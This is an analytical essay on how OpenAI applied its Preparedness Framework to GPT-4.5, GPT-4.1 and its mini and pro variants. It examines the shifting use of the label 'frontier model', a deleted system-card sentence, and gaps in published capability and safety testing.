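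That arrangement might suit the general rule quite well, since a specialist in each field can judge whether a model could reach the threshold there. It works less well for deciding whether a model is "frontier", which is a question about the whole model. Constantin argued in the article that no single team now held the whole picture, but OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does.

The reporting line above her also matters. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, was leaving. An executive responsible for both the progress of research and the safety of its results feels the pressure Karnofsky described from both sides. The SAG is supposed to provide a check, but in November OpenAI wrote only that its decisions on whether a model's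 protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the SAG. None of this can explain the exemption of GPT-4.1, which came more than a year earlier.

### How to tell convenience from principle

OpenAI's discretion does not prove bad faith, because someone has to apply any rule. Even with a threshold based on training compute, someone has to count the compute. Mowshowitz's proposals would make OpenAI's discretion easier to check. He wants the company to state the assumptions behind each evaluation, such as which safeguards are in place and whether customers can fine-tune the model, and to test again when an assumption no longer holds.

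The same approach would work for exemptions. OpenAI could write that a new model was distilled from an older one, scored no higher on the automated biology and cybersecurity tests, had the same safeguards and had fine-tuning switched off. If the company later switched fine-tuning on, anyone could see that the stated reason no longer held.

A published reason would still be OpenAI's own account of itself. Under version 2, outside evaluation happens only when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it. Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, much as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for company accounts in the United States. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, co-sponsored a California bill that the state's attorney general could enforce with civil penalties, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Publishing reasons is a small step compared with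 these, but it would usefully constrain OpenAI, because critics could use the reason given for one release to challenge its decision on the next.

If OpenAI applies a principle, its reasons should stay the same when the circumstances do. An explanation that changes under questioning is a warning sign, and Google gave one in 2026. That February it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher writes that when the Midas Project asked about risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied. Google then added that it had run further evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to the group that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. OpenAI's edit to its GPT-4.5 paper matters because a label that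 changes after publication would be a similar warning sign.

Exemptions that coincide with launch pressure are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 came out just before o3 and o4-mini, which fits the view that OpenAI skipped safety reporting to save time, but also the view that it sensibly assigned its testers to the riskier models. Coincidence is also likely. If a company launches a major model every eight weeks, and critics count any exemption within two weeks before or after a launch as suspicious, half of all exemptions will look suspicious by chance. A fair test would check whether similar models are exempted more often in busy periods than in quiet ones.

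The most useful evidence is a variant outperforming the model OpenAI tested, because outsiders can often measure this. A higher score in a relevant field undermines the claim that the older result still applies, though it does not show that the variant has crossed a threshold. The check matters particularly for pro variants such as gpt-5-thinking-pro, which OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes as gpt-5-thinking run with extra computation in parallel. If OpenAI retests when a variant pulls ahead, or explains why the lead is harmless, it is following its own argument about marginal risk. The critics' explanation becomes the more likely one if OpenAI cites the old report without addressing the lead.

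## Whether "frontier model" has kept one meaning: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released the GPT-4.5 system card on 27 February 2025, shortly before its livestream and announcement. In the card's preparedness chapter, OpenAI wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model), and that it improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than ten times. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported for Fortune that the company deleted the line hours later, "for reasons unclear". In April, OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and it published no system card for that model.

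### The deleted sentence

In February, OpenAI gave two reasons for the label. GPT-4.5 had no "net-new frontier capabilities compared to previous reasoning releases", and it scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most preparedness tests. Both are comparisons with OpenAI's own products, whereas the July 2023 commitments used the best models in the industry as the point of comparison.

OpenAI did not use the word consistently within the card either. The training chapter is headed "Pushing the frontier of unsupervised learning". Unsupervised learning here means training a model to predict very large amounts of text, which is the method behind the GPT series. According to Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5*, OpenAI said on the livestream that GPT-4.5 was "really at the frontier" of this method. The persuasion chapter describes a test of how well "each frontier model" can manipulate another model,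 and GPT-4.5 is one of the models tested. That phrase may well be standard wording from an earlier card, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI thought about GPT-4.5 in particular.

According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet*, OpenAI removed two claims from the original PDF of the system card, one about frontier status and one about efficiency. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article from the time of the launch, confirms that the card linked from the announcement no longer had the line about frontier status. The web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* gives the same four risk ratings and overall finding as the first version.

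None of these accounts quotes an explanation from OpenAI. The Algorithmic Bridge guesses that the company realised too late that the two claims were bad publicity, because readers would ask why a more efficient model cost so much more and why OpenAI was selling one that wasn't at the frontier. Kahn put the price at 15 to 30 times that of GPT-4o. Mowshowitz, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord, noted that OpenAI has made safety commitments that apply only to frontier models, so calling its largest model non-frontier could exempt it from them.

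Publicity seems the more likely motive, because OpenAI also removed the efficiency claim, which has nothing to do with whether the commitments apply. But this is a guess, since OpenAI gave no explanation. It could easily have said so if it had decided that the label was wrong. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI to state officially that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and to promise that any future model using more compute than its previous ones would automatically count as one. OpenAI came closest to answering on 15 April, when it put GPT-4.5 on the list that accompanied its promise to report on frontier releases.

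### What the preparedness tests found

The SAG rated GPT-4.5 medium risk overall, with Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. Under the beta framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, so GPT-4.5 qualified. Mowshowitz pointed out that the Low ratings were lower than the reasoning models' ratings, and he accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the release brought no new risks.

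OpenAI based the biology rating on a finding that GPT-4.5 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. To test cybersecurity skills, it gave the model 12 attempts at each of more than 100 hacking challenges. The model solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at university level and 2% at professional level.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.5 was weaker than its other models holds up well against deep research, its research agent. GPT-4.5 scored lower on at least nine tests and tied on three. The main results for which OpenAI gives figures are these:

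| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 85% | 90% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 18% | 28% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 72% | 72% |
| OpenAI's coding interview questions | 79% | 79% |
| Fixing real software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 38% | 68% |
| Multi-step tasks in a computer terminal | 40% | 78% |
| Medals in machine-learning competitions | 11% | 11% |
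| Freelance programming tasks | 20% | about 46% |
| Tricking GPT-4o into saying a codeword | 72% | 24% |

The gap to o1 and o3-mini was smaller. Both scored 86% on the hazardous biology questions, one point above GPT-4.5, and tied with it at 11% in the machine-learning competitions. o1 led by six points on correcting laboratory protocols. GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1 at freelance programming and worse than o3-mini on the coding interview questions. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, tested an earlier checkpoint for a week and placed it between GPT-4o and o1. It estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks lasting about 30 minutes half the time.

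Persuasion was the exception. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a codeword without the other working out what the word is. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-4o, the best result of any model OpenAI tested. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another, which was given $100, to hand over some of it. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, also the highest rate, but deep research took more money, 21% of the total available.

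OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-4.5's tendency to ask for two or three dollars at a time. Across 1,000 conversations, $100,000 was available, and deep research took about $21,000 of it. GPT-4.5 took less than that from 570 payments, so its average payment was below $37. GPT-4.5 led on MakeMeSay and on one of the two measures in MakeMePay, and OpenAI called its performance on these tests "state-of-the-art".

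This result seems to conflict with the claim of no new frontier capabilities, since persuasion was one of the four risks that the beta framework tracked. OpenAI could respond that success at fooling GPT-4o does not reliably predict success at fooling a person. It was already reconsidering how to measure persuasion, because real influence operations also depend on repetition, targeting and distribution. It also claimed only that GPT-4.5 trailed on "most" of the tests, which allows for a lead on these two. But if a lead in a single tracked risk is enough to make a model frontier, GPT-4.5 was frontier by OpenAI's own results, contrary to the company's label.

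### What the beta framework required

The beta framework was still in force, so OpenAI had to test GPT-4.5 if its effective compute had more than doubled, whether or not it was called a frontier model. OpenAI reported running automated preparedness tests throughout training, from early checkpoints to the model it launched.

The deleted claim about efficiency is relevant to the doubling, but effective compute also depends on the amount of computation used. If GPT-4.5 was ten times as efficient to train as GPT-4, its effective compute could have stayed within double GPT-4's only if OpenAI had used at most a fifth of the computation, which is hard to believe because GPT-4.5 was the largest model it had ever made.

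OpenAI may have been writing loosely and meant that it used ten times as much computation. Interconnects gets this figure by guessing that the model had five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-4 and twice as much training data. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* also infers a possible factor of ten from OpenAI's remark that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities". If the factor was ten, effective compute rose at least tenfold, unless OpenAI's algorithms had become worse. Training would then have passed two, four and eight times the starting level and required tests at each of those three points.

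On either interpretation, GPT-4.5 easily met the trigger relative to GPT-4. The efficiency figure might instead refer to the cost of running the model, as The Algorithmic Bridge interprets it, in which case it is not evidence about training.

The comparison with GPT-4o is closer, because that model was newer. A commenter on *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-4.5 and 10²⁶ for GPT-4o, a threefold increase. The commenter also thought OpenAI had overtrained GPT-4o, meaning it gave a smaller model more data than is efficient to make it cheap to run. On this estimate, a more efficient run could have matched GPT-4o with half the computation, or 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so effective compute rose sixfold. Another commenter thought the figure for GPT-4o was too high, and a lower figure would make the increase larger. These are guesses from prices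 and numbers of chips, but the increase is above the threshold in all of them.

The July 2023 commitments required OpenAI to publish reports only for models ahead of the whole industry, and GPT-4.5 probably wasn't one. Kahn reported that many early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, and that it appeared to lag Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to publish a report, but it published a full system card in February anyway.

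### GPT-4.1 and a different consequence

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, a day before version 2 of the framework and two days before o3. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes those two models as the first launch under version 2, so GPT-4.1 fell under the beta version, as GPT-4.5 did. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 had no separate system card because it was not a frontier model.

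OpenAI said that neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4.1 was a frontier model, but it used the label differently each time. In February's GPT-4.5 card, it based that conclusion partly on preparedness scores, so readers could check the conclusion against them. For GPT-4.1, it gave the label as its reason for not publishing a card. OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 privately and reached the label in the same way, but it gave readers no preparedness scores to check.

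In May, when OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, Johannes Heidecke gave a fuller explanation. He said GPT-4.1 added no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as speech), added no new ways of interacting with the model, and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. He concluded that its safety considerations differed from those of frontier models.

The comparison with o3 was reasonable in May, when paying ChatGPT users already had that model. It works less well for the original release on 14 April, because o3 itself was not yet on sale. The relevant comparison for marginal risk that day was with o1, o3-mini and deep research. OpenAI could answer that some customers already had access to o3's abilities through deep research, which ran on o3, as Interconnects notes. GPT-4.1 may well have been weaker than o1 too, but Heidecke's comparison does not establish that.

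When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it warned that it might not keep the model in its API, the service through which developers build on its models, because GPT-4.5 was so expensive to run. According to *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini*, the GPT-4.1 models then took its place. So OpenAI published a full safety report on the model it was withdrawing but none on its replacement.

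### Four meanings of "frontier"

Some people use "frontier" to mean the largest model. Interconnects says that "GPT-4.5 is a frontier model" because it was the largest the public had ever been able to test. Mowshowitz's proposed rule about compute rests on the same idea. By this standard, GPT-4.1 almost certainly wasn't frontier, judging by its much lower price than GPT-4.5's.

A model's size is worth tracking because it may indicate what further training could bring out. Interconnects cites research showing that the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models works better on bigger models, and suggests that GPT-4.5 could serve as the base for later ones. Mowshowitz thought GPT-4.5 was less dangerous than deep research, but wondered what would happen if OpenAI added reasoning. He said he would have big worries if a company released the weights of such a model. OpenAI did not release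 GPT-4.5's weights, and a reasoning model built on it would be a new release with its own tests. The potential for further training is a good reason to watch a large model closely during development, but a weaker reason to call the chatbot that OpenAI sold a frontier model.

"Frontier model" ordinarily means the most capable model or, as Kahn defines it, a system at the leading edge of technological capability. OpenAI used this meaning when it compared GPT-4.5 with o1 and its other recent releases, and when Heidecke compared GPT-4.1 with o3. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4.1 was a frontier model in this sense.

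A model can also do something new without being the best overall, which seems to be what OpenAI means by "net-new frontier capabilities". GPT-4.5's persuasion scores are the strongest evidence that it was frontier in this sense, but its factual knowledge also supports the case. It answered 62.5% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 47% for o1 and 15% for o3-mini, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4.5 knew more than its predecessors but evidently did not count this as a new capability. It is unclear how large an improvement must be for OpenAI to count it as one.

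Heidecke's remark about modalities and ways of interacting introduces a meaning of "frontier" that depends more on the product than on the model's intelligence. This meaning makes sense for safety, because a model that can speak or operate a browser creates risks that the same model in a text box does not. GPT-4.5 took in text and images and produced text, like earlier models, so it was no more frontier in this sense than GPT-4.1.

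### Whether one standard fits

On the most charitable reading, which combines Heidecke's two points, a release is frontier if it is more intelligent than anything OpenAI already offers or if it lets people use AI in a substantially new way. This rule excludes both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. It fits the deleted sentence from February, the spokesperson's statement in April, Heidecke's explanation in May and the argument from marginal risk.

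The rule fits the list that OpenAI published on 15 April less well. Four of the six releases clearly meet it: GPT-4o could listen and speak, o1 could reason, and Operator and deep research could act on the web. o3-mini and GPT-4.5 are harder to place. o3-mini beat deep research on the coding interview questions, so OpenAI might say it belonged on the list because it was unusually good at some things. But GPT-4.5 led in persuasion, so if leading in one field is enough, it belongs there too and the February label was wrong. It is hard to see how o3-mini qualifies if only overall intelligence or a new way of interacting counts.

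OpenAI can avoid this contradiction by saying that the list included reports it had published voluntarily. The term "frontier model" could then have kept one meaning. But frontier status would not explain why GPT-4.5 got a system card and GPT-4.1 did not, because OpenAI called both models non-frontier.

A better explanation might be that OpenAI could predict less about GPT-4.5 than about GPT-4.1 before testing. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5 and renamed it when it failed to show the expected leap. Nobody could have known in advance what such a large training run would produce, so extensive testing was essential, and publishing the results then took little extra work. GPT-4.1 was a cheaper model, and OpenAI may have felt able to predict what it could do. That would be a sensible reason to treat the two differently, but OpenAI did not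 give it. OpenAI said instead that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, though it had said the same of GPT-4.5 in the first version of that model's card.

Even if OpenAI applies the charitable rule faithfully, whether a model counts as frontier depends on when OpenAI releases it. Mowshowitz mentions speculation that GPT-4.5 finished training in the summer of 2024. Had OpenAI released it then, before the first o1 model came out in September, it would probably have been the company's most capable model as well as its largest. By February 2025, the same model was no longer frontier. That is defensible if the purpose is to measure added risk, since o1 had come out in the meantime. But OpenAI then has to say which model it is comparing a release with, and the spokesperson did not name one in the statement about GPT-4.1.

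## Whether mini and pro variants stay within what was tested

OpenAI sells most of its models in several versions. A mini variant is smaller and cheaper than the main model of its family, and a pro variant is usually the same model with more computation for each answer. When one system card covers a whole family, readers have to assume that the variants are no more dangerous than the model OpenAI tested most thoroughly. OpenAI's results show that this assumption can be wrong. In 2025 the mini version of GPT-5 did better than the full model at simulated attacks on computer networks, and in 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro passed an expert benchmark in biology that GPT-5.5 did not.

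### How OpenAI has documented its mini models

OpenAI did not treat its small reasoning models as behind the frontier because of their size. It covered o1-mini in the same system card as o1, and o4-mini in the same card as o3. In January 2025 it gave o3-mini its own card. That model was the first from OpenAI to be rated Medium for autonomy, because of its improved coding and research engineering. Four weeks later the company rated the much larger GPT-4.5 Low in the same category.

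OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with mini and nano versions, and published no system card for any of them. Its spokesperson told TechCrunch the reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and did not mention the smaller versions. OpenAI presumably thought the reason applied even more strongly to them. Size alone could not justify that, because o3-mini had just shown that a small model can be very capable. OpenAI could have given the better reason that the GPT-4.1 models lacked the reasoning training that had made o3-mini so capable, but it did not.

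OpenAI went back to one system card for the whole model family with GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) focuses on the two main models, one that answers quickly and one that reasons, and puts most results for the smaller models in an appendix.

| Small model | Where OpenAI documented it | Preparedness testing it discussed |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Card shared with o1 | Yes |
| o3-mini | Its own card | Yes, with a Medium rating for autonomy |
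| o4-mini | Card shared with o3 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 mini and nano | No card | None |
| GPT-5 mini (reasoning version) | Card shared with GPT-5 | Cybersecurity and coding |
| GPT-5 nano | Card shared with GPT-5 | None by name |

OpenAI ran preparedness tests on the small models that could reason and mostly left out the others, which fits a policy based on capability better than one based on size. GPT-5 nano is the exception. It is a reasoning model, but OpenAI's discussion of preparedness doesn't mention it in the test results or among the models behind its biological safeguards. The appendix does give nano's results on ordinary safety tests, such as whether it refuses to produce hateful content.

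Nano may well be too weak to need either. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 11% correctly without web access, against 22% for the mini and 55% for the full reasoning model. These scores are decent evidence about biology, where much of the danger comes from what a model knows, but worse evidence about hacking, where persistence can matter more than knowledge. It would have been enough for OpenAI to explain in one sentence why nano needed no further tests.

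### Where the smaller GPT-5 did better

OpenAI tests models' hacking ability partly on a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to find weaknesses and combine them to reach a goal. For GPT-5, it used five scenarios and gave each model 30 attempts per scenario. The full reasoning model solved none of them without help. The mini model solved one of the easier scenarios twice, by gaining higher privileges on a small network.

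This difference could easily be luck. If the two models were equally able and two successes fell at random among their 60 attempts, the mini would get both about a quarter of the time. The results with hints are better evidence of a difference. When OpenAI supplied a rough plan, the mini solved the same scenario consistently, while the full model solved it only occasionally. The mini was also the first model to solve a harder scenario, an attack on an online shop.

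OpenAI thinks the mini probably scored higher because it typically worked for longer than the full model. If so, the mini did not know more about hacking, and the full model might have done as well if OpenAI had pushed it to continue. In that case, the full model's score understated what an attacker could get out of it.

The way OpenAI scores these tests makes small differences look large. Its main measure is the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in two of 30 attempts scores about 65%, because a random selection of 12 includes at least one success that often. A model that succeeds in none of the 30 scores zero. The measure is sensible for attacks because an intruder usually needs to get in only once.

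OpenAI concluded that the whole GPT-5 series was below High in cybersecurity. The mini solved one scenario unaided, in two of 30 attempts, but that scenario was easy and required little depth, and the mini needed considerable help with the others. This is far below High, which means removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. The conclusion is convincing because OpenAI tested the mini. If it had used the full model's results for both, it would have reported that GPT-5 could solve nothing on the range without help.

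The mini was strong in other areas too. It and the full model had the two highest scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software issues. On a set of difficult medical conversations, the mini scored 40.3%, below the full model's 46.2% but above the 31.6% of o3, the previous flagship. A small model can therefore be weaker than the full model in its family and still outperform the previous flagship.

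OpenAI also checked the mini's biological safeguards separately. On difficult prompts that expert testers wrote to extract dangerous information, the mini answered safely 93.6% of the time and the full model 92.1%. OpenAI monitored all of the mini's traffic for biological misuse, as it did for the full model. For this model, then, OpenAI published the checks that the argument from marginal risk requires.

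It is also becoming harder to tell from a model's name whether it is a small, cheap version. By late 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed documents for models called GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

### How more computation makes the same model stronger

A pro variant can outperform the base model without further training. GPT-5 Pro uses a technique that OpenAI calls parallel test-time compute. "Test time" is when a trained model answers questions, and "parallel" means that it makes several attempts at the same question at once. The system then has to choose one attempt or combine them into one answer. OpenAI does not explain in the GPT-5 card how the system does this.

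Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails eight times in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A system that gives the same model eight attempts and always recognises a correct answer would therefore succeed 83% of the time, more than four times the rate for a single attempt.

Real gains are smaller, partly because attempts are rarely independent. A model may average 20% because it always solves one problem in five and never solves the rest, in which case eight attempts still give 20%. If it instead solves half of the problems 40% of the time and never solves the other half, eight attempts raise its score to 49%.

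Results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, show how large this effect can be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in the institute's tests, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 52.4% of single attempts at expert-level hacking tasks and solved 71.4% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved nearly 98% in five attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts and solved 90.5% of the tasks in five, compared with more than 99% under the same assumptions. The margins of error are up to 20 points, but the shortfall for GPT-5.4 is larger than that.

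Those figures count a task as solved if any attempt worked, which assumes a perfect selector, but a pro model has to pick out the right answer itself. If it picks a correct answer only 60% of the time when one is present, the 83% in the example falls to 50%. Choosing the most common answer can even be less accurate than making a single attempt. If the model is right 20% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the right answer wins a majority of eight attempts only about 1% of the time.

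How well a base model's results predict its pro version's therefore depends on how OpenAI scores the test. In the hacking tests, OpenAI gives the base model 12 attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds, which is equivalent to always picking the best attempt. A pro model that makes eight attempts before giving one answer would not be expected to beat that score, though it would probably do better if it also had 12 tries. In several of the tests for AI self-improvement, such as SWE-bench Verified and the replication of research papers, OpenAI measures the success rate of single attempts, which leaves much more room for a pro version to score higher.

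### What OpenAI published for o1 pro, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro

OpenAI introduced o1 pro in December 2024 as a version of o1 that used more computation when reasoning, and did not give it its own system card. OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, about two months after o3, wrote that it "uses the same underlying model as o3", and referred readers to the o3 card. A commenter quotes that line under a LessWrong post about later pro models, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026; "SOTA" means "state of the art").

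The same discussion quotes Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, on o3-pro. He said the point of calling the document a system card was that "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should say so. Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro included in the charts because its results presumably differed from o3's.

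OpenAI was more explicit about GPT-5 Pro. It wrote in the GPT-5 card that safety results for the base model "are strong proxies, and therefore we did not rerun these evaluations". That sentence is in the chapter on ordinary safety tests, such as those for refusals, jailbreaks and deception. Most of these tests measure behaviour more than capability, and extra attempts by the same model will probably not change its behaviour much. They could still change it a little, because a selector that prefers detailed answers might also prefer the attempt in which the model failed to refuse.

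OpenAI did test GPT-5 Pro for biology, reasoning that parallel computation can raise some scores and that GPT-5 was already near the High threshold. It treated both versions as High. OpenAI reports that o3 was the best model on unwritten laboratory know-how, ChatGPT agent was the best at correcting published protocols, and the base GPT-5 was the best at correcting unpublished ones. If it included GPT-5 Pro in all three comparisons, the extra computation did not produce the best result in any of them.

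OpenAI listed the systems it ran on the cyber range: o3, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5's mini version. It did not list GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5 had solved nothing there unaided, so OpenAI had reason to expect that Pro would also stay far below the High threshold. But the mini version's results showed that a model's score could depend on how long it kept working, and Pro is designed to do more work on each problem.

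### What section 3.1 asks for

In section 3.1 of version 2, OpenAI writes that its tests should approximate everything an attacker could extract from a covered model, "including by using the highest-capability tier of system settings". The tests should also use the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools or organises its work.

This wording makes it difficult to use the base model's results for the pro version. OpenAI does so on the grounds that GPT-5 Pro is GPT-5 in a different setting. But if Pro is a setting, and the most capable one on sale, section 3.1 calls for tests of GPT-5 in that setting. If Pro is a separate model, the base model's card does not automatically cover it, and OpenAI has to ask whether Pro is itself a frontier model. Either way, OpenAI would need to test Pro or explain why it can predict the results.

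OpenAI can reply that the tests only have to "approximate" an attacker's best result, and that it treats every result as a lower bound. Predicting a pro version's score is good enough when the base model is far from a threshold. If the threshold for High on a test is 60% and the base model scores 5%, a pro version that scores 15% doesn't change the conclusion. If the base model scores 55%, OpenAI has to test the pro version too. The company followed this reasoning when it tested GPT-5 Pro in biology. This is a sensible way to apply section 3.1 without running every test twice, but OpenAI has not said how close to a threshold a base model has to be before the pro version needs its own tests.

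A commenter on the LessWrong post offers another defence. Attackers can build their own scaffolds, for example by asking the base model the same question many times and having it choose the best answer. If OpenAI has found the base model safe even when used this way, its own scaffold should add no new danger. The argument depends on OpenAI's tests including such a scaffold. It is also incomplete, as the commenter acknowledges, because customers cannot see the model's full reasoning and so cannot copy OpenAI's method exactly. OpenAI's scaffold may be better at selecting answers than any that an outsider could build.

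### The criticism of GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) treats the Thinking model as High in both biology and cybersecurity and finds no plausible chance that it would reach High in AI self-improvement. GPT-5.4 Pro was available to users on Pro and Enterprise plans and to developers through the API, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*.

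Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected that the card covered only the Thinking version. They thought Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research and cyberattacks, and they could find no published safety tests of it. They extrapolated the biology claim from general benchmarks, but they also had some evidence from Pro's predecessor that they had found by accident.

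While researchers were testing another company's model, an AI agent helping them ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, at a cost of $6,000. Pro did much better than they expected from Thinking. On questions about figures in scientific papers, it scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro eight weeks before Opus 4.6 came out, so the researchers guessed that Pro had led the field in some potentially dangerous biology tasks for about two months. They could not compare their result with OpenAI's because the GPT-5.2 system card covered only the instant and thinking versions.

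The post was corrected after readers pointed out the earlier statements about o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro. The corrected version says that Pro is probably the Thinking model with more computation around it, and that others had raised the issue before. It still recommends that a small independent team test such releases, because OpenAI had measured GPT-5 Pro in biology and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

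The correction weakens the title of the post, since OpenAI had tested the underlying model at length. The authors also called it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous content also applied to Pro. The model was already under High safeguards in two categories, so a better score there would have required new safeguards only if it approached Critical. Outsiders lacked information on how much closer to Critical the strongest product on sale had come.

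OpenAI does not appear to have answered the post publicly. Seven weeks after releasing GPT-5.4 Pro, it published the GPT-5.5 card, in which it explained its policy on pro models more fully than before.

### What OpenAI tested on GPT-5.5 Pro

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI again generally treats the base model's results as strong proxies for Pro's. It tests Pro separately where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks" or the safeguards the model needs. This approach is close to the most sensible reading of section 3.1, and the separate tests proved worthwhile.

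One of them asks multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that is hard to find in writing. A consensus of experts scores 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below that, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI reports the Pro score in a single sentence and leaves it out of the accompanying chart. Pro's lead over the experts is tiny, and OpenAI does not treat 80% as the threshold for High or Critical. But anyone who relied on the base model's result would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's best system was below the experts.

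The gap was wider on a test of basic biochemistry, which covers skills such as predicting the products of chemical reactions. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. Pro's gain over GPT-5.5 was about five times as large as GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI had decided in advance that a 30% jump between models would call for further investigation. It measures the jump in percentage points, so Pro's gain of 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking is well below the threshold. As a proportion of the earlier score, the gain is 27%, just below the threshold. OpenAI's wording allows either measure, and a proportional threshold would be much stricter for a test on which models still score low. OpenAI also notes that the test covers general skills that are associated with biological risk but do not directly contribute to it.

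In cybersecurity, OpenAI did not give Pro the hacking challenges because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale. Skipping them saves money but provides no information about Pro, since a test can't show whether another model is better once the base model has the top score. On a benchmark of real weaknesses in web applications, both versions did slightly better than earlier models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 cyber range scenarios but gives no cyber range results for Pro.

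However, OpenAI ruled out Critical with a test that probably demanded more of the model than the Pro setting does. GPT-5.5 searched for vulnerabilities in widely used, well-defended software for days at a time, following many lines of investigation in parallel. A separate system checked whether any attack worked. GPT-5.5 found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI writes that the main obstacle was judging which leads to pursue and how to develop them, not the breadth of the search. Parallel attempts mainly add breadth, so this is fairly good evidence that Pro would not have reached Critical either.

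The evidence is not conclusive, because UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 kept improving with more computation, up to the highest limits the institute tried. No one had yet found the point where more computation stopped helping.

OpenAI gives the least support for using GPT-5.5's results as a proxy for Pro's in the AI self-improvement category, where it discusses GPT-5.5's results without mentioning Pro. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on a test of finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, so a system that makes several attempts and keeps the best could score much higher. OpenAI may have had good reason to think Pro would stay below High, a level it equates with a strong mid-career research engineer, but it did not explain how it accounted for Pro's extra computation.

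In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called the card as a whole "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, though he thought the model unlikely to pose big new risks. But the card is more informative about pro models than earlier ones were. Readers can see that the gap between the two versions is sometimes large, and can ask why OpenAI measured it only in some tests.

### What a general index could show about pro models

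Outsiders could look for gaps in capability between a pro model and its base model with a general index, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. If the best score on an index rises steadily, the gap can also be expressed as the time the best score takes to rise by that amount.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the best score rises by 12 points a year and a pro model scores two points higher than its base model. The pro setting's gain would then be equal to about two months of progress. If the base model had scored only one point higher than its predecessor, the pro setting would have added more capability than the new base model did, and a company that fully tested only the base model would have fully tested only the smaller gain.

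Any such index is an estimate. Outside testers may have fewer results for pro models because those models are so expensive to run, so two or three unusual scores could shift a pro model's total.

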